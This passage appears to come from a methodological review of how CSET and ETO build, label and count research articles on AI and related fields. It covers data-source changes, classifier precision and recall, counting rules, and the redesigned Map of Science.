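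Improvements can distort comparisons too. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, found that the rewrite and its later updates increased the number of references recorded for journal articles from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) by 15 percent. For SAGE, which publishes much social science, the increase was under 2 percent. Engineering papers would therefore gain citations faster than sociology papers even if no one cited them more, which would affect the corpus's citation percentile because it ranks both fields together. Haupka advises researchers to state which version of OpenAlex they used. Users of ETO's tools can note the date of the last update but cannot go back to an earlier version of the corpus.

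### Recent and unpublished research

Publishers and databases take time to process new work, so ETO uses a conservative rule of thumb and treats the most recent two years as possibly incomplete. As of December 2026, those years are 2025 and 2026. A chart that includes them can show a false decline in research because of the delay. The April 2026 update of Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which takes its figures from the Country Activity Tracker, avoids this by stopping at 2024.

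Older totals also keep changing. ETO's analysis of global AI research counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017 to 2022, while the *Research Almanac* had over 1.34 million for the same years in December 2024. Late additions probably explain part of this rise of about a tenth, and changes to CSET's models may explain some too. CSET added to the delay by pausing updates to many of its tools around the turn of 2025 while it worked on the new sources.

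The two-year rule covers articles that arrive late, but not affiliations that a publisher never sends. Those affiliations began to disappear from OpenAlex with articles from 2024, so the world total for 2024 may be nearly complete while the totals for individual countries are not.

The corpus does not include unpublished research. ETO believes that its sources cover the large majority of published research in English, but military and commercial work may stay secret or never be written up, and ETO cannot estimate how much of this work exists. If a company stops publishing its AI research but continues the work, its paper count falls just as if it had closed the laboratory.

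## From labelled articles to published counts, 2020 to 2026

ETO's tools count articles as AI, robotics or cybersecurity research based on labels from CSET's models. CSET tests the models for precision, the share of labelled articles that belong to the subject, and recall, the share of articles on the subject that get the label. The table gives CSET's latest published results.

| Label | Method and year of test | Precision | Recall |
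|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Model trained on arXiv, 2023 | 89% | 87% |
| Natural language processing | Model trained on arXiv, 2020 | 86% | 86% |
| Computer vision | Model trained on arXiv, 2020 | 87% | 81% |
| Robotics | Model trained on arXiv, 2020 | 78% | 73% |
| Cybersecurity | Model trained on arXiv, 2024 | 80% | 75% |
| AI safety | Model trained on combined rules, 2023 | 73.1% | 79.8% |
| Large language models | Prompts to a language model, 2024 | 88% | 100% |
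| Chip design and fabrication | Prompts to a language model, 2024 | 86% | 73% |

All these models run only on articles from 2010 onwards that have an English title or abstract.

### AI as arXiv's authors define it

Experts disagree about what counts as AI. Dunham and colleagues recount that when the publisher Elsevier asked outside specialists to choose keywords for the field, they could not agree on a common set. CSET avoided the problem by using arXiv, where authors choose categories for their papers and editors check them. It treats a paper as AI if it has at least one of six categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, computation and language, robotics, or multiagent systems. CSET trains a language model to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether it has one of these categories, then runs the model on the rest of the corpus. It uses separate models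 for the subfields and cybersecurity. Any article labelled as language processing, vision or robotics also gets the AI label.

CSET can retrain the model as authors' use of the categories changes, whereas someone has to revise a keyword list by hand. CSET's 2019 list found 43 percent of arXiv's AI papers from the previous decade, and it did worse the older the papers were. The first trained model found 85 percent, with a precision of 83 percent. By the time *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) reported the present model's results, arXiv had 130 percent more AI papers to learn from. The present model also builds on SPECTER, a language model trained on the text of papers and the citations between them.

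### How the AI model does outside arXiv

About 16 percent of the arXiv papers in the test were AI papers. *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) cites an estimate of only 3.8 percent for the whole literature. Precision falls when a subject is rarer, even if the model is just as good at telling articles apart. The test results imply that the model wrongly labels about 2 percent of arXiv's other papers. At the same error rates, among 10,000 articles of which 400 are about AI, it would correctly label 348 and wrongly label 192, for a precision of 64 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because arXiv's other papers come mostly from computing, mathematics and physics and can resemble AI papers, while the whole literature includes articles on subjects such as medieval poetry that are easier to reject.

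CSET tested recall on papers from 13 leading AI and machine-learning conferences. The model found 81 percent of them in a test by Schoeberl and colleagues and 73 percent in a test by Toney-Wails and colleagues, which used fewer papers from the same conferences. Some of the papers it missed were not about AI. It found only 21 percent of papers from the World Wide Web conference, which also publishes work such as a study of the Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace. That explanation is less plausible for the 30 percent of papers it missed from the International Conference on Machine Learning. Many of the conference papers are also on arXiv and were in the model's training data, so its recall on papers outside that data could be even lower.

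The models' accuracy is less certain in medicine and agriculture because arXiv has no categories for them. In 2020, Dunham and colleagues did not run their models on subjects that had little in common with arXiv, but CSET now runs them on all subjects. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 combine AI and medicine, roughly a tenth of all AI articles. CSET does not appear to have published a test of the AI label on medical articles.

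### Four ways to find AI articles

Schoeberl and colleagues also compared the model with three other methods on 72.6 million articles from 2010 onwards. The corpus still included Chinese-language articles from CNKI at the time.

| Method | AI articles found | Share with a Chinese affiliation | Share of conference papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in English and Chinese | 2.49 million | 44% | 50% |
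| Research fields | 2.72 million | 41% | 44% |
| Model trained on arXiv | 2.71 million | 38% | 81% |
| Research clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 76% |

Three of the totals are close, but the methods often selected different articles. Together they selected five million articles, of which all four selected only about 595,000. The choice of method changed China's share by nine percentage points and the American share by only one. CSET recommended the trained model for English text and keywords for Chinese text.

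Researchers at Fraunhofer ISI, a German institute that studies innovation, read the same comparison differently. In *Definition of the research and innovation field of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Beckert and Kroll (2024) judged CSET's keyword list the best suited to structuring the field, because they wanted terms that describe the parts of AI research, which a yes-or-no classifier cannot supply. The list is a poor choice for counting articles, since it missed half of the conference papers. Beckert and Kroll noticed that it lacked "transformer" and "large language models", and compiled their own list with 19 main entries and 72 subentries. They also mistook the 70 million articles in CSET's test, which covered all subjects, for articles about AI.

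### Research fields from Wikipedia

CSET assigns disciplines and fields to each article by comparing its text with Wikipedia. Its software turns the Wikipedia page on a field, together with the sources the page cites, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It does the same for the article's text, then compares the two embeddings using cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

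Suppose an article's embedding is (3, 4) and the embedding for genetics is (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. As vectors, both have length 5, so dividing by 5 × 5 gives a similarity of 0.96. If the embedding for media studies is (4, −3), its similarity to the article is 0. Real embeddings contain more numbers. CSET's had 250 in the version described in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024).

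Besides the 19 disciplines and 281 fields, CSET scores articles against 102 subfields and 706 topics, such as reinforcement learning and machine translation. These subfields and topics belong to nine fields of special interest, including AI, semiconductors and virology.

Every article gets three disciplines, so a paper in pure algebra gets two besides mathematics. Aiken and colleagues checked that related fields, such as business and economics, had similar embeddings, and that unrelated ones, such as biology and political science, did not. This tested the fields' embeddings but provides little evidence about the labels on individual articles. ETO considers the labels reliable in aggregate but warns that some individual ones are questionable.

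### The AI safety label

AI safety has no arXiv category, so ETO wrote its own definition, which includes robustness, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the articles and agreed with ETO's staff on 75 percent of them.

These articles were too few to train a good model directly, so ETO added 15,000 unmarked AI articles and wrote 83 labelling functions. Each function is a simple rule that votes for or against the label, or abstains. For example, a rule might vote for the label if an abstract contains the phrase "value alignment". Sixty-nine of the rules looked for words, patterns or dates, and the other 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. About five rules voted on the average article, and at least one voted on 99 percent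 of them. Software called Snorkel Flow combined the votes into provisional labels, and ETO trained a logistic regression model on those labels.

In the test, the model's precision was 73.1 percent and its recall 79.8 percent. If those rates hold across the corpus, about 731 of every 1,000 articles labelled "AI safety" are labelled correctly. Those 731 are 79.8 percent of all the safety articles, so the true total would be 731/0.798, or about 916. The raw count would be about 9 percent too high, because the 269 wrong labels outnumber the 185 missed articles.

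The rates may not hold, mainly because safety articles were much more common in the test than they are likely to be in the corpus. ETO's published scores imply that about 31 percent of the test articles concerned safety, and that the model mislabelled about 13 percent of the rest as safety articles. If only 5 percent of AI articles concern safety and the model makes errors at the same rates, only about 240 of every 1,000 articles it labels as safety would be labelled correctly, and the true total would be about 300. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because ETO took some of the test articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, where even articles that don't concern safety are hard to tell from those that do.

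An article must also have the AI label to count as AI safety research, which could raise the estimate of the true total. Suppose that the AI model finds 87 percent of safety articles, which is its recall on arXiv, and that its misses are unrelated to those of the safety model. The two models together would then find 69 percent of safety articles, and 731 correct labels would imply a true total of about 1,050. The rules date from about 2023, so they may miss safety research that uses newer terms.

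### Labels for language models and chips

CSET created its newest labels using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than training a model. It gave Gemini each article's title and abstract, with a prompt to summarise the article in one sentence covering its motivation, problem and methods. With a second prompt, it had Gemini classify the summary as about developing large language models, about designing or making chips, or neither. To save computing, CSET considers only AI articles for the language-model label. For the chip label, it considers only articles with chemistry, engineering, physics or materials science among their top three disciplines.

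CSET tested both labels on a random sample that people had marked by hand. A recall of 100 percent for language models means that Gemini found every such article in the sample, but Aiken and colleagues do not give the sample's size. Their count of 58,764 language-model articles equalled about 2 percent of the AI articles found in 2023. At that proportion, a sample of 500 AI articles would have included only about ten on language models, and missing one would have cut recall to 90 percent.

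The count has since more than doubled. The December 2024 count covered all years from 2010, while ETO now reports more than 130,000 articles for 2019 to 2024 alone. Late additions and changes to CSET's sources and models could both have contributed.

### How the tools count articles

The Country Activity Tracker takes its AI articles from the corpus and its data on patents and investment from elsewhere. It counts an article once for each country where at least one author's organization is based. If 60 of 100 articles have only American authors, 20 have only Chinese authors and 20 have both, the United States gets 80 and China 40, for a total of 120. If the tracker split each joint article equally, the totals would be 70 and 30. Counting joint articles in full makes the American lead look smaller, at 2 to 1 instead of 2.3 to 1.

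The public dataset behind the tracker, ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, marks the years with incomplete article counts. It has no such mark for citations, although recent citation data are probably incomplete too.

The Research Almanac uses the same counting rule for countries. It covers more subjects but includes only articles with an English title or abstract. For most academic subjects, it counts each article under its top three subjects, so the discipline totals add up to about three times the number of articles. ETO acknowledges that this makes the totals for individual subjects higher than users may expect. The top-three rule does not apply to AI and its subfields because they have their own models.

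In the Almanac's current figures, China has slightly overtaken the United States in research on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating machines. Of roughly 23,000 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, 19 percent have authors at Chinese organizations and 18 percent at American ones. The difference is about 230 articles, but ETO rounds the shares, so it could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 460. Filling in missing affiliations could erase a lead this small, while including Chinese-language articles would probably widen it. The growth rates are better evidence of a shift, since China's output rose 268 percent over the period and America's only 28 percent. Each country has about 26 percent of the most cited tenth of articles.

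PARAT counted articles, patents and AI workers for several hundred companies, including the whole S&P 500. An article by authors from Microsoft, Pfizer and a university counted in full for both companies. PARAT also credited many subsidiaries' articles to their parent companies, which the corpus does not do. Its measure of highly cited work compared AI articles only with other AI articles from the same year.

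ETO closed PARAT on May 11, 2026, to concentrate on other tools, according to ETO's *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT*. The data remain available for download, but ETO last updated them on October 14, 2025, and the workforce figures date from late 2024.

### The new Map of Science

The Map of Science displays CSET's research clusters. Until December 2025 these depended on citations alone, so a cluster could include articles on quite different subjects because one happened to cite another. The new method also uses the similarity of titles and abstracts. ETO describes these steps:

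1. CSET's software connects articles that cite each other and articles with similar text. It measures similarity with a multilingual model, so it can connect articles in different languages.
2. It sets aside recent and poorly connected articles. It keeps those that are more than four years old and cite at least ten others, and those that are more than 1,000 days old and have at least one reference and one citation.
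3. It runs the Leiden algorithm five times and drops any link whose two articles share a cluster in fewer than three of the runs.
4. It runs the algorithm again on what remains. As in 2021, it then dissolves the smallest clusters and adds their articles, along with those it had set aside, to the clusters with which they have the strongest links.

Text similarity should help most with articles that have few recorded citations, such as many of the Japanese ones in the first corpus. It helps less when an article has no abstract. ETO says the new clusters are more coherent but does not appear to have published a measurement of their coherence.

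The old map had more than 120,000 clusters and the new one has nearly 92,000. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* points out that the old clusters have no exact counterparts in the new map. A user therefore cannot measure a topic's growth by comparing its old cluster with a new one. CSET last calculated the clusters in 2025, and it assigns each later article to the existing cluster it cites most. A topic that emerges in 2026 cannot have its own cluster until CSET recalculates the clusters. ETO still forecasts clusters' growth with the 2021 model, which CSET tested only on clusters formed from citations.

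### The counts in other publications

Many readers see CSET's figures through other organizations, whose descriptions can be out of date. In November 2025, Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described the tracker's figures as covering "English- and Chinese-language scholarly publications". That was accurate when CSET had CNKI and searched it with Chinese keywords, but the tracker no longer counts articles that are only in Chinese. Readers who rely on the description will therefore think China's total is more complete than it is. Some Chinese-language articles still count because they also have an English title or abstract. In the 2023 comparison, 19 percent of the articles that the AI model labelled had some Chinese text.

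Stanford's AI Index no longer uses CSET's article counts. Its 2025 and 2026 editions take publications from OpenAlex and label them with the CSO Classifier, a program that matches titles and abstracts to about 15,000 computing topics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 AI publications for 2024, whereas the 2023 edition, which used CSET's data, counted about 496,000 for 2021. The new series more than doubled between 2013 and 2024. Its 2024 figure is almost half lower than CSET's 2021 figure mainly because it covers only English-language publications in computer science, while CSET's included Chinese-language work and AI research in every subject. Even without the Chinese-language work, the Almanac's figures imply about two million AI articles for 2019 to 2024, or more than 300,000 a year.
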